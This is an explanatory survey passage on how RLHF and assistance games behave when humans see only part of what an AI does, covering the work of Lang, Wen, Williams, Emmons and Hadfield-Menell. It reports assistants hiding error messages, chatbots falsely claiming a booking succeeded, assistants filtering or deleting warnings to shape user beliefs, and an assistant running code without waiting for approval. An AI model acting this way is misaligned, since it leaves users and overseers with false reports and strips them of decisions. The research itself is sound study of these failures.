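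More suspicion does not always help. When p is above 1/3, the best policy is to try installing CUDA with ordinary logging, and an evaluator whose h is above the threshold gets it. When p is below 1/3, the assistant should stop after the drivers, but it never learns to stop under RLHF, whatever the evaluator believes. A hidden failure produces the same log as stopping, and there is always some chance of a visible success, so discarding errors looks better than stopping by p[10 + h(5 + r)]. A trusting evaluator again gets hidden errors. A suspicious one gets overjustification, where the assistant tries an installation it should have skipped and logs the failure so that she won't think it hid one. With p = 0.1, r = 1 and h = 0.9, stopping is worth 1 but looks like −4.4, while the logged attempt is worth −2.5 and looks like −2.5.

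### The unnecessary report

In the other example, the assistant has installed the programming language Python and may go on to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the installer prints an error if it fails and nothing if it succeeds. It also has a verbose setting, which prints a long report that the evaluator would prefer not to read. Success is worth 5, minus r if the report comes with it, and failure is worth −1. When the log doesn't mention NumPy, she believes with probability d that the assistant installed it quietly. With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the returns after the Python installation are:

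| The assistant | True | Looks like, d = 0.9 | Looks like, d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 0 | **4.5** | 0.5 |
| installs quietly | **2** | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| installs with the full report | 1.5 | 1.5 | **1.5** |

If the evaluator is optimistic, with d above [p(6 − r) − 1]/5, which is 0.3 here, RLHF teaches the assistant to stop, and she gives it credit for a library that it never installed. If she is pessimistic, with d below 0.3, RLHF teaches it to print a report that she does not want. RLHF never teaches the quiet installation that she wants, whatever d is, because to her its success looks the same as stopping and its failure looks worse.

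Lang and colleagues checked both thresholds by training on the choices of a simulated evaluator. The hidden-error example matched the theory exactly, and the NumPy example matched it except at four settings. The mismatch probably arose because the simulation learned one reward for each state, while in the NumPy example no set of state rewards adds up to G_obs. After Python is installed, a failed NumPy installation looks 1 + 5d worse than stopping. If the assistant tries NumPy without Python, the failure looks only 1 worse, because that log is unambiguous. A single reward for the failed state cannot match both differences.

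### Correcting for her view

If the learner knows B, it can predict her choices from the expected returns of what she saw and search for the reward that fits them best. Lang and colleagues compared this with ordinary RLHF in four cases, all with r = 1, and gave the learner the simulated evaluator's exact choice probabilities:

| Case | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that models her view | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|
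| CUDA, p = 0.5, h = 0.5 | discards errors | discards errors | logs errors |
| CUDA, p = 0.1, h = 0.9 | tries, logs errors | stops | stops |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, d = 0.9 | stops | installs quietly | installs quietly |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, d = 0.1 | prints the report | installs quietly | installs quietly |

Modelling her view restored the best policy in three cases out of four. More data would not fix the remaining failure, because when the log shows that CUDA is installed, she cannot tell whether the assistant was discarding errors. If she thinks both possibilities are equally likely, her choices depend only on the average value of the two kinds of success. Rewards of 9 for an ordinary success and 11 for a success with errors discarded therefore fit her choices as well as 10 for each. With rewards of 9 and 11 and p = 0.5, discarding errors is worth 3.5 and logging them is worth 3.

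The general statement uses two linear maps. Γ turns a reward on states into a return on runs, and its image, im Γ, is the set of return functions that some state reward produces. B turns a return on runs into an expected return on observations, and its kernel, ker B, is the set of return functions whose expected return is 0 for every observation. Adding a function that is in both sets to G changes none of her choices. Lang and colleagues prove that her choices determine G up to a constant and a member of ker B ∩ im Γ, the set they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity is a property of the CUDA example itself, so it is also present in the second row of the table, where the learner still found the best policy, which they attribute to luck.

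The NumPy example has no ambiguity because reward depends only on states. The human can't distinguish a quiet success from stopping after Python, but the rewards for starting, having Python and stopping also appear in runs that she sees unambiguously. Those runs determine the value of stopping, and her judgement of the silent log then determines the value of a quiet success. If a return could be any function of the run, nothing would connect these values and the ambiguity would remain.

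In the CUDA example, an assistant in an assistance game would average over the reward functions that fit, weighted by its beliefs, as in the office-supplies game, instead of settling on one. If it thought 9 and 11 exactly as likely as 11 and 9, both successes would be worth 10 on average, and it would log errors. That result depends on its prior, which her choices cannot correct.

Knowing B is a demanding requirement, because B can differ between evaluators and nobody forms probabilities over complete histories of a computer. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed B leads to only a small error in the inferred return. For the case with ambiguity, they give an example where a return function fits all her choices, but the policy that maximises it is worse than the one that maximises J_obs. In their examples, the assistant can choose what the log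 records, but the model leaves out assistants that influence what she sees by telling her how their own actions turned out.

### The closed café

An assistant that learns by watching a person act, as in CIRL, has the same problem. Suppose Ana walks to a closed café, and the assistant considers two explanations. Either she wants coffee, in which case a closed café is worthless to her, or she enjoys standing outside closed cafés. The assistant gives the second explanation a prior probability of 0.01, and assumes that she takes a worthwhile walk 99% of the time and a pointless one 1% of the time.

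If the assistant assumes that she knows the café is closed, her walk is pointless under the coffee explanation, and one trip raises the probability of the odd taste from 0.01 to 0.5. If the assistant allows a 30% chance that she thinks the café is open, a coffee lover would make the trip about 30% of the time, and the probability of the odd taste rises only to about 0.03. The assistant can then help by telling her the opening hours. A second trip would reasonably raise the probability to about three quarters, because she has now seen the locked door.

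*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers beliefs and preferences together. In its example, someone crosses a grid of streets by a roundabout route, passes a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian café. The person may have wanted noodles and believed that the shop was open, or may have taken the long way round to avoid a tempting doughnut shop. The program assigns a probability to each combination of beliefs, preferences, degree of impatience and degree of randomness, according to how well it explains the route. Its conclusions about belief and preference are therefore linked. If the person was confident that the noodle shop was open, a strong liking for noodles best explains the route. If not, the route is no evidence about whether the person likes noodles.

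When 40 people wrote their own explanations of this route, the three most common kinds were also the three that the program rated highest. The program's inferences in such cases are therefore roughly like people's. This does not show that either is right, because the walker was a line on a diagram and had no true preferences to recover. Evans and colleagues also say that the field needs standards other than human inferences.

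People can also be wrong about what their actions do. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) considers a user whose choices make sense given how she thinks the controls work. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she understands the controls, and it learned the wrong rewards from such a user in a simulated grid. The paper's method first infers her beliefs about the controls from her behavior on tasks with known goals, then uses those beliefs to infer her reward on new tasks. It recovered accurate rewards in the simulation. Estimating beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this method.

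The known tasks provide most of the information needed to separate her beliefs from her reward. Without them, many pairs of belief and reward explain the same behaviour. One known task is not enough, because anything she does on it makes sense if she believes that every action leads straight to the goal. With several goals, one set of beliefs has to explain all of her behaviour.

Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play a game about landing a spacecraft. The players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did, and many crashed. The researchers' program inferred what each keypress was meant to achieve and took an action that would achieve it. With this help, players landed successfully more often, and their average agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The program neither knew the players' rewards nor tried to infer them,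 so the evidence that the method recovers rewards comes only from simulated users.

In a partially observable assistance game, the assistant has to infer both θ and what the human has observed from each of her actions. An optimal policy pair specifies how to make these inferences, but real people's policies aren't known, so the designer has to supply a model of what they believe. Similarly, the designer in the heroin example had to specify how wanting the drug relates to asking for it.

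### Evidence from language models

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes a model better or only more convincing. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, to answer questions about long passages and to solve programming problems, both tasks with known right answers. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or ten minutes to judge a program. They could see all the material but didn't have time to check all of it.

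| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model from general chat ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

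The share of correct outputs barely rose in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it isolates the change in how convincing the wrong answers were. After training, models defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests and were harder to read.

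The programming task is close to a direct test of optimising G_obs. In a pilot study, evaluators checked programs mainly by writing simple tests, 2.4 on average, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The passage task is a less direct test because its specialised reward model was learned from people who had no time limit, and errors in that reward model may explain part of the result. The experiment measures overestimation but not overjustification.

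*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a closer match to the hidden error message. A user asks a chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. A language model simulated the users, who tended to give a bad rating when the chatbot mentioned the error. After repeated training on these ratings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk users out of the trip, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book.

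Users gave their ratings during the conversation, before any of them could have turned up at an airport without a ticket. Real users who later changed their ratings would weaken the incentive, but only if the developer waited for those changes. Williams and colleagues also tried mixing safety data into the training and using another language model to filter out bad conversations. These measures helped in some of their four settings and backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation. They distinguish vulnerabilities that only some users have from limits that everyone has, such as the partial view. To flatter only gullible users, a chatbot has to identify them, which is unnecessary in the booking task because no user can see the tool's error.

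### Beliefs about features

A belief over every possible run of a chatbot and its tools would be impossible to write down. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace it with a belief about features, the few high-level properties a person cares about. They return to a 2017 experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but this looked like a grasp and got a good rating.

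In their model, every run ξ has a true strength λ_ω(ξ) for each feature ω, and on seeing o the evaluator believes in a strength ε_ω(o). The value she puts on the feature is R_ω. The true return and her rating are then

G(ξ) = Σ_ω λ_ω(ξ) × R_ω and rating(o) = Σ_ω ε_ω(o) × R_ω.

Suppose the human gives a rating of 10 when the hand is in front of the ball and 0 when it is far away, and the learner's model of her includes the fact that she mistakes a hand in front of the ball for one grasping it. The learner then infers that a grasp is worth 10. It assigns a return of 0 to the run in which the hand only hovered, whereas ordinary RLHF would have assigned 10.

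The return here need not be a sum of rewards on states, which was the assumption that removed the ambiguity from the NumPy example. How much the ratings determine depends on the range of her beliefs. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if her ratings determine the return of every run. This holds whenever the true features of each run are a weighted sum of the features she believes are present after various observations. Suppose the hand sometimes crushes the ball but the video never shows it. Her believed strength for "crushed" is then always 0, so no number of ratings will reveal that she minds. Showing her a simulated clip with visible damage would solve this, and the theory allows clips made for that purpose.

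The learner would also have to know which features she thinks in, but Lang and Forré prove that it can use a different set, as long as the set is complete and can represent every combination of returns and ratings that hers can. A linear translation from the learner's features to hers is enough, if it is also consistent with her beliefs about what she sees. Lang and Forré tentatively suggest that the internal features of a large pretrained model could supply such a set, but the paper is theoretical and does not test this. Besides representing the state of the ball, the model would have to predict that she will think it is intact when the hand has crushed it out of view.

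## When the assistant controls what the human sees

An assistant trained with RLHF can gain by discarding error messages, because its score depends on how the log looks. In an assistance game the payoff depends on whether the installation worked, so a clean log has no value by itself. Emmons and colleagues proved that an assistant should still sometimes show the human less than it can, even though the two share a reward, and they found three reasons for it to do so.

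### Comparing two views of the same state

Suppose one sensor always reports correctly whether the coffee pot is full, and another is right four times in five. The accurate sensor is strictly more informative, because someone who has its report can imitate the poor sensor by reversing the report at random one time in five, but can't recover the accurate report from the poor one.

Let P(· | s) be the distribution of what the human observes in state s under one signal, and Q(· | s) the distribution under another. Q is a garbling of P, and so at most as informative, if there is a random rule F that turns an observation drawn from P(· | s) into one with distribution Q(· | s) for every state s. The same F has to work in every state, because the person applying it does not know the state. Many pairs of signals can't be ranked this way. For example, neither a sensor for whether the pot is full nor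 one for whether it is hot is a garbling of the other.

An assistant's action is observation-interfering if another available action has the same effect on the next state and the immediate reward but gives the human a strictly more informative signal, whatever action she takes. An assistant that unplugs a camera to charge her phone does not interfere in this sense, because the phone would not charge if the camera stayed plugged in.

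The definition of interference depends on how informative the observations are, not on whether they are true. If an assistant swaps the words "succeeded" and "failed" in every log, the swap is not interference, because a reader who knows about it can swap them back and learn exactly as much as from the honest log. But a reader who doesn't know about the swap will be wrong every time. The definition also ignores what the human has already seen. If she read the machine's Linux version an hour ago and it cannot have changed, hiding it now may still count as interference. Emmons and colleagues consider this second gap minor, since none of their results depends on it.

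### Turning the log back on

In the first example, an assistant works on a remote machine where logging is off. It can try to install CUDA with logging off, or turn logging on first. Either way, the installation succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Not running it is worth 0.

With logging off, running the experiment has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With logging on, she runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore switches logging on and reveals its own failures.

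This assistant has no private information, meaning that the human's observations always determine the assistant's. Emmons and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has an optimal policy pair in which the assistant never interferes. Their proof starts from an optimal pair in which the assistant does interfere, and replaces the interfering action with its more informative alternative, which has the same effect on the world. The human can then apply F to what she sees and act on the degraded version exactly as before, so the pair earns the same reward. If the extra information is useful to her, she can do better by not degrading it.

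To do this, she must know when the old policy would have interfered, and she does because she can work out everything the assistant has observed.

### The filtered list

The situation is different when the assistant has private information. Suppose a human wants to install CUDA and asks for a list of available versions. Ten versions exist, only some are available, and only some of those work with the other software on her machine. Only the assistant can see which versions are compatible. Before she reads the list, the assistant can strike out any versions, which gives it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 options. Every option except striking out nothing is interference. She then picks a version and earns a reward of 1 if it is available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

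Suppose versions 2, 4, 5 and 9 are available and only version 5 is compatible. With the full list, she has to guess and is right one time in four. If the assistant strikes out the incompatible versions, she sees only version 5 and earns 1. The game always contains at least one version that works, so filtering always earns 1, the highest possible reward. An assistant that always shows the full list has no way to tell her about compatibility. Every optimal policy pair in this game therefore includes interfering actions.

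The human doesn't need to know any of this. She picks a version from the list as if nobody had altered it. Emmons and colleagues say such a human observes naively, meaning her policy is a best response to some assistant that takes no interfering actions. If a thermometer reads 37 degrees, she acts as though it is 37 degrees and does not treat the number as a signal from the assistant.

The assistant has no need to interfere if it can send the human messages rich enough to carry everything it observes. It can then show her the full list and add that only version 5 will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that with such a channel there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant takes no interfering action and the human observes naively. Once both players know the same things, the game also becomes a problem for a single decision maker, which is probably easier to solve than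 the NEXP-hard general case.

The theorem assumes that messages take no time or effort and that she understands them. In practice, messages take time to read and people and machines misunderstand each other, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter even for assistants that can write to their users. They also point out that assistants already search the web and return only a summary. A good summary deliberately leaves out information, as the filtered list does.

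### Single actions and whole policies

The filtered list seems to contradict a classic theorem of decision theory, that free information never makes a single decision maker worse off, because she can always ignore it.

The apparent contradiction comes from judging each action alone. If, for all the human knows, the assistant struck out versions at random, the shorter list gives her strictly less information than the full one. If she knows that it strikes out exactly the incompatible versions, she can infer from a list containing only version 5 that version 5 works, which she could never learn from the full list. But she no longer learns which incompatible versions are available, so neither list is a garbling of the other.

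Emmons and colleagues therefore add a second definition, for policies, which assumes that the human knows which policy the assistant follows. A policy interferes if, at some step, another policy would have the same effect on the world and the reward but give her a more informative signal. The filter interferes at the level of actions but not at the level of policies.

Every partially observable assistance game provably has an optimal policy pair without interference at the policy level. As with the log, the human can always degrade a more informative signal herself, so a more informative policy is never worse. But there can be infinitely many policies, and each might have a more informative one above it. The proof therefore chooses, at each step, an optimal policy that minimizes her average uncertainty about the state, measured as entropy. Such a policy exists. Any more informative policy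 would also be optimal and would leave her with even less uncertainty, which is impossible because the chosen policy already attains the minimum.

The policy selected in the proof may look like constant interference if one considers only its actions. Suppose a display shows a random number between −20 and 0 when it is cold outside and between 0 and 40 when it is warm. The assistant has some idea of the temperature and can overwrite the display with any number. Always writing 12 destroys the little information the display had. But always writing its best estimate gives the human more information than the default display, even though the assistant overwrites every number.

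The policy-level definition also covers omissions. If the assistant knows that a door is locked and the human is watching, trying the handle would show her that it is locked. Neither trying the handle nor leaving it alone changes the world, but leaving it alone keeps that information from her, so it counts as interference.

Emmons and colleagues also show that a human who knows the rules of the game and the assistant's fixed policy can form calibrated beliefs about the state, whether or not the assistant interferes. Her beliefs are calibrated if, for example, the things she considers 70% likely turn out to be true 70% of the time. She treats the assistant as part of the environment and updates as usual. Ana did this when she knew that her assistant hung pictures in front of dead gardens, so a green view left her 50% sure the garden was alive. If the assistant changes its policy between rounds,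 she also needs to know its rule for changing. If she doesn't know the policy, a calibrated probability distribution over possible policies is enough.

Interference therefore leaves such a human less certain but not systematically wrong, which is why Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception". The condition is hard to meet in practice. A chatbot user's experience of it, and perhaps its reputation, don't tell her its policy or how the next round of training will change it.

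### A false choice that reveals a preference

In the second case, the human is the one who lacks information. She wants to run a job on a computing cluster and chooses between two machines. Some machines are built around graphics chips (GPUs), and the rest around ordinary processors (CPUs) from either Intel or AMD. She cares a great deal about whether a machine uses GPUs or CPUs and only a little about the brand. The assistant knows neither preference. It will see what she picks and later have to choose a GPU or CPU machine for her.

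Today both machines are CPU machines, one from each brand. Getting her preferred brand is worth 1 to her, and getting her preferred type in the later job is worth 10. Suppose the two preferences are independent, and she is equally likely to prefer either brand and either type.

| The assistant | Her choice today | Later job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| shows both machines as they are | 1 | 5 | 6 |
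| makes one look like a GPU machine | 0.5 | 10 | **10.5** |

If she sees two CPU machines, she takes her preferred brand, and the assistant later has to guess which type she prefers. If she sees what looks like a GPU machine and a CPU machine, she picks the type she prefers. She then gets her preferred brand only half the time, but the assistant knows which type she wants for the later job.

Another policy pair also earns 10.5 without interference. The human picks the first machine if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs, even though neither is a GPU machine. But the two players must agree on this code in advance, and Emmons and colleagues think real people are unlikely to play this way. They call a human naive if she takes what is immediately best for her whenever her choice has no effect on later states. In this game, the assistant interferes in every optimal policy pair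 with a naive human, at the level of both actions and policies.

A channel for messages from the assistant to the human would not help here, because the assistant has no private information. The need disappears if the human can also send messages, because she can then state her preference. Asking her would be the obvious solution for a single decision, but Emmons and colleagues have in mind an assistant that makes so many decisions that asking each time would be a burden. If the players rely on a code instead, it helps if she sticks to it. In their repeated game, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have the human change policy rarely so that the assistant can keep up.

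If she knew the assistant's policy, she would stay calibrated here too. If GPU machines are on offer half the time, and the assistant invents one whenever they are not, she would believe that a GPU machine on her screen has a 50% chance of being real, which is correct.

### A reader who makes mistakes

The third reason applies when neither player has private information and no one needs to ask anything. The human is choosing between two flags for a command. One is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, but she doesn't know which is which. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which names the better flag but doesn't say how much better it is. The summary is a garbling of the manual, so showing it is interference.

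A perfectly rational human would choose the better flag after reading either, and earn 4 on average. Suppose instead that she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1.

| She reads | What she thinks the better flag is worth | Chance that she picks the worse flag | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| the manual, large difference | 7 | 0.1% | 6.99 |
| the manual, small difference | 1 | 26.9% | 0.73 |
| the manual, on average | | 13.5% | 3.86 |
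| the summary | 4 | 1.8% | **3.93** |

When the manual shows that the flags differ little in value, she becomes careless and picks the worse one more than a quarter of the time. With the summary, she expects the better flag to be worth 4, so she takes reasonable care every time. She makes slightly more mistakes than with the manual when the difference is large, but far fewer when it is small.

The summary's advantage depends on how reliable she is. With β = 0.1 the manual earns her 2.60 and the summary 2.39, and the summary overtakes the manual at a β of about 0.77. With β = 5 the summary is still better, but only by 0.003, because she now makes few mistakes with either. Emmons and colleagues prove a general version of this for single decisions. If β is close enough to 0, extra information never hurts. If β is large enough, she does better without information that shows only how much better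 the best option is and never changes which option is best. They also prove that for every β there is some game in which the assistant has to interfere. Multiplying all the rewards by a number affects her choices in the same way as multiplying β by it, so a suitable rescaling of the flags example gives such a game for any β.

If she made no mistakes, the theorem about the log would apply, and there would be an optimal pair in which she gets the manual. The assistant gains here from her not knowing what the manual says, and a message channel would not help because the manual already contains everything the assistant knows.

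Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying the manual is longer and easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include length. The result comes entirely from the Boltzmann assumption that people choose more carelessly when less is at stake. That assumption is plausible, but other models of human error would give different answers, and Emmons and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

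### How much to hide

Their simulation is a game in which interference can help or harm the human. Each of five products has two scores drawn at random between 0 and 1, and a product is worth the sum of its scores. The human sees the first score of each product, and the assistant sees the second score of some of them. The assistant can hide k products, and the human then chooses among the rest with probability proportional to exp(β × first score). Hiding a product can keep her from choosing one with a low second score, but that product may also have a high first score. For any fixed k, the assistant's best policy is to hide the k products with the lowest second scores, counting each score it cannot see as 0.5.

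Emmons and colleagues ran 30,000 simulated trials for each setting. They first gave the assistant two private observations and varied β, which measures how reliably the human chooses, from 0.01 to 100. At β = 0.01 the human chose almost at random, and the assistant did best by hiding four products, which made the choice for her. As she became more reliable, hiding too many products reduced the reward more, so the assistant had to weigh this loss against the benefit of hiding some. They then varied the number of private observations from 0 to 5. With none, each additional hidden product lowered the reward, but with more observations, hiding more products raised it up to a point.

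The two extremes of human reliability are simple enough to work out exactly, and they show the same pattern:

| Human's choice among visible products | Second scores the assistant sees | Hide 0 | Hide 1 | Hide 2 | Hide 3 | Hide 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.13 | **1.21** |
| Highest first score | 0 | **1.33** | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Highest first score | 2 | 1.33 | **1.35** | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.21 |
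| Highest first score | 5 | 1.33 | 1.38 | **1.42** | **1.42** | 1.33 |

Hiding products helps little when the human chooses well. An assistant that sees two scores adds only about 0.02 by hiding one product. If it sees all five scores, it can reach at most 1.42 by hiding products. If it could tell her the scores, she would pick the product with the highest total, which is worth about 1.48 on average.

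The simulated assistant must choose k in advance, so it hides two products even when all the second scores are high. An assistant that could adapt k to what it saw would do at least as well. Emmons and colleagues do not know whether the trends hold in other games, and this one does not let the assistant ask the human about their preferences.

### Altering the view to make beliefs truer

An assistant can also change what a person sees in order to correct her beliefs. In *Assisted Perception*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020) observe that people misread their surroundings in systematic ways. They describe an assistant that makes its own estimate of the state, predicts what the user would believe after each observation it could show her, and shows the one that should bring her beliefs closest to its own. It measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability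 distributions are the same and grows as they become more different.

The assistant does not need to know the user's goal, because it tries to make her beliefs accurate and leaves the decisions to her. It does need a model of how she forms beliefs, which the designers sometimes supply. Otherwise, the assistant learns one by asking her after each practice task what her goal was and looking for the beliefs that would make her actions sensible.

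Twelve people tried the system on four tasks:

| Task | The user's difficulty | What the assistant showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | She saw one row of pixels at a time | The most informative rows first | 74.2% correct, against 71.7% with rows in random order |
| Driving a simulated car | The video kept freezing | A predicted picture of the present | Higher scores |
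| Finding a goal on a grid | Her map left out some of the objects | Objects that she knew and that were in only one place | Reached the goal faster |
| Keeping a spacecraft level | She probably underestimated its tilt | An indicator that exaggerated the tilt | The craft tilted less |

In the spacecraft task, the assistant showed the user an exaggerated angle instead of the true one, which probably gave the user a more accurate belief. This is not interference as Emmons and colleagues define it, because each true angle has its own exaggerated angle, and a user who knew the rule could recover the truth. Naming only one nearby object when the assistant could have listed them all would be interference, even though it helps a user who cannot take in a long list.

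Reddy and colleagues could not measure what their participants believed, so the improvements may have had another cause. In the spacecraft task, the assisted rounds always came after the unassisted ones, so practice could have contributed, although performance improved sharply when the assistance began. Simulated users provide more direct evidence. In a simulated house, users who could take in only one object at a time reached their goal 73% of the time with ordinary descriptions and every time with the assistant's. The typical probability they assigned to their true location rose from about 0.18 to about 0.49.

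The method assumes that the user keeps reading the display the same way after the assistant starts altering it. If she noticed the exaggeration and discounted it, she would underestimate the tilt again until the assistant updated its model of her. Reddy and colleagues report that users' adaptation tends to help in practice.

*Assisted Perception* rewards the assistant for the accuracy of the user's beliefs. *More Than Irrational* (2025) also models people with biased beliefs, but its assistant chooses whatever leads to the highest expected long-run reward, given how such a person will react. An assistant in an assistance game does the same, so a true belief is useful to either assistant only if it leads the person to act better.

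### Do assistance games remove the incentive to deceive?

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft. They write that assistance games "remove incentives for deception" because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward, not on human feedback. Later in the paper, they write more cautiously that such games "could remove" these incentives.

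Their reasoning is sound for one incentive, winning approval. The assistant that switched logging on had nothing to gain from looking successful. But in their game, the human's policy depends on the full state and the goal. She sees every block, so the assistant cannot hide anything from her, and its good behaviour in Minecraft is no evidence of how it would behave in games where it could hide things.

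When the human sees only part of the state, whether the assistant can mislead her depends on how she interprets what she sees. If she knows the assistant's policy and reasons correctly, it cannot systematically mislead her, because her beliefs stay calibrated. If she takes her observations at face value, it can mislead her, and sometimes it should. The filtered list leads her to believe that versions 2, 4 and 9 are unavailable, which is false. On the cluster, she believes she has been offered a GPU machine. The assistant produces these beliefs because they lead her to act in ways that raise the reward. *AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs for an end other than the truth. By this definition, which Lang and colleagues adopt, both assistants deceive her for her own good.

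The risk is easier to see when the assistant is less certain. Take the payoffs from the logging example, and suppose the installer sometimes prints a warning. The warning is a false alarm with probability p, and otherwise it means the installation is broken. The human runs the experiment unless she sees a warning. An assistant that can delete warnings expects p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 from deleting one and 0 from leaving it, so it deletes the warning whenever p is above 2/3. At p = 0.9, she gains 0.7 on average from each deletion. But in one case in ten, she runs a broken experiment that the warning would have stopped, and she never learns that there was a warning.

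An assistant trained as Laidlaw and colleagues train theirs could learn to delete warnings from the logs. They fix a model of the human and then look for the assistant's best response to it. If the modeled human takes logs at face value, nothing the assistant does to the logs will make her trust them less, so the assistant loses nothing in the long run by deleting warnings. A human who noticed the deletions would start to check for herself, but the assistant would take this into account only if the human model used in training included it.

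Letting the human know the assistant's policy doesn't fully solve the problem either. If the two players can settle on any code, an assistant that swaps "succeeded" and "failed" gets as much reward as an honest one, as long as the human knows about the swap. The next person to read the logs, who doesn't know the code, would be wrong every time. If the human instead takes logs at face value, the assistant has a reason to use words in their ordinary sense, but also a reason to delete the warning.

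Suppose the assistant is instead rewarded for making her beliefs accurate, as in Reddy and colleagues' work. Suppose also that she thinks a false alarm and a broken installation equally likely when she sees a warning, and puts the chance of a broken installation at 1 in 10,000 when she doesn't. With p = 0.9, the divergence between the assistant's belief and hers is 0.37 if it leaves the warning and 0.60 if it deletes it. It therefore leaves the warning, so she doesn't run the experiment and forgoes the 0.7. If the assistant could also tell her that nine in ten of these warnings are false alarms, and she believed it, she would run the experiment, earn the same 0.7 on average, and know the risk she was taking.

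## When the assistant defers to a human who sees less

An assistant that deletes a warning takes a decision away from the human. It could do so more directly by disabling its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an assistant that shares the human's payoff would disable the switch. An assistant unsure of her payoff gains by leaving the switch alone, as long as she knows the payoff and acts on it. The result changes when the assistant knows things that she doesn't.

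### Why an unsure assistant waits

In the off-switch game, the assistant is considering one action, such as placing an order. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action to a human and wait for her to allow it or switch the assistant off. The action is worth U to both of them, and shutdown is worth 0. The human knows U, while the assistant has only a probability distribution over it.

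Suppose the assistant thinks the order is worth 4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. If it waits, she allows the good order and stops the bad one, which is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 on average. The gain of 1.8 is the average loss she prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative.

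Her mistakes weaken this incentive, and they matter more when the assistant is confident. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 2.8 − 4.6e, so the assistant should wait as long as she errs less than about 39% of the time. An assistant that is 99% sure the order is good should wait only if she errs less than about 1.5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. In their own calculations, the human errs less when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error, and shows that the assistant's choice depends on only five statistics.

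A designer could make the assistant wait more often by making it less sure than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this lowers the value it produces, with a steeper drop when it has more actions to choose from. They also note that an off switch is useful even if the assistant knows the human's utility function exactly, because she may know something about the world that the assistant doesn't. They do not analyse the reverse case, in which the assistant knows something the human doesn't.

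### The file-deletion game

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which both players can have incomplete information. Chance picks a state S, and each player receives an observation that depends on it. The assistant then acts, waits or switches itself off, as before. Both players receive u_a(S) if the action goes ahead and u_o(S) if it doesn't. The human's preferences are part of S, and she observes them, so this is a partially observable assistance game with a single decision.

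In their main example, she wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code for the job, which suits either the old version (legacy code) or the new one (modern code), and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
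|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she has to decide from her version alone. On 1.0, the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The pair then earns (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking:

| With legacy code, the assistant | With modern code, it | She allows the code on | Average payoff |
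|---|---|---|---|
| waits | waits | 2.0 | 1 |
| runs it | waits | 2.0 | **7/4** |
| switches itself off | waits | 2.0 | 5/4 |
| waits | runs it | 1.0 | 3/4 |
| runs it | runs it | (it never asks) | 1/2 |

She reasons correctly, but if the assistant always waits, her answer about legacy code is wrong on both systems. She refuses it on 1.0, where it works, and allows it on 2.0, where it fails. When the assistant sees legacy code, waiting is therefore worth −1/2 on average, and running the code is worth 1. Her answer about modern code is right on both systems, so the assistant waits when it sees modern code.

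### Who should decide

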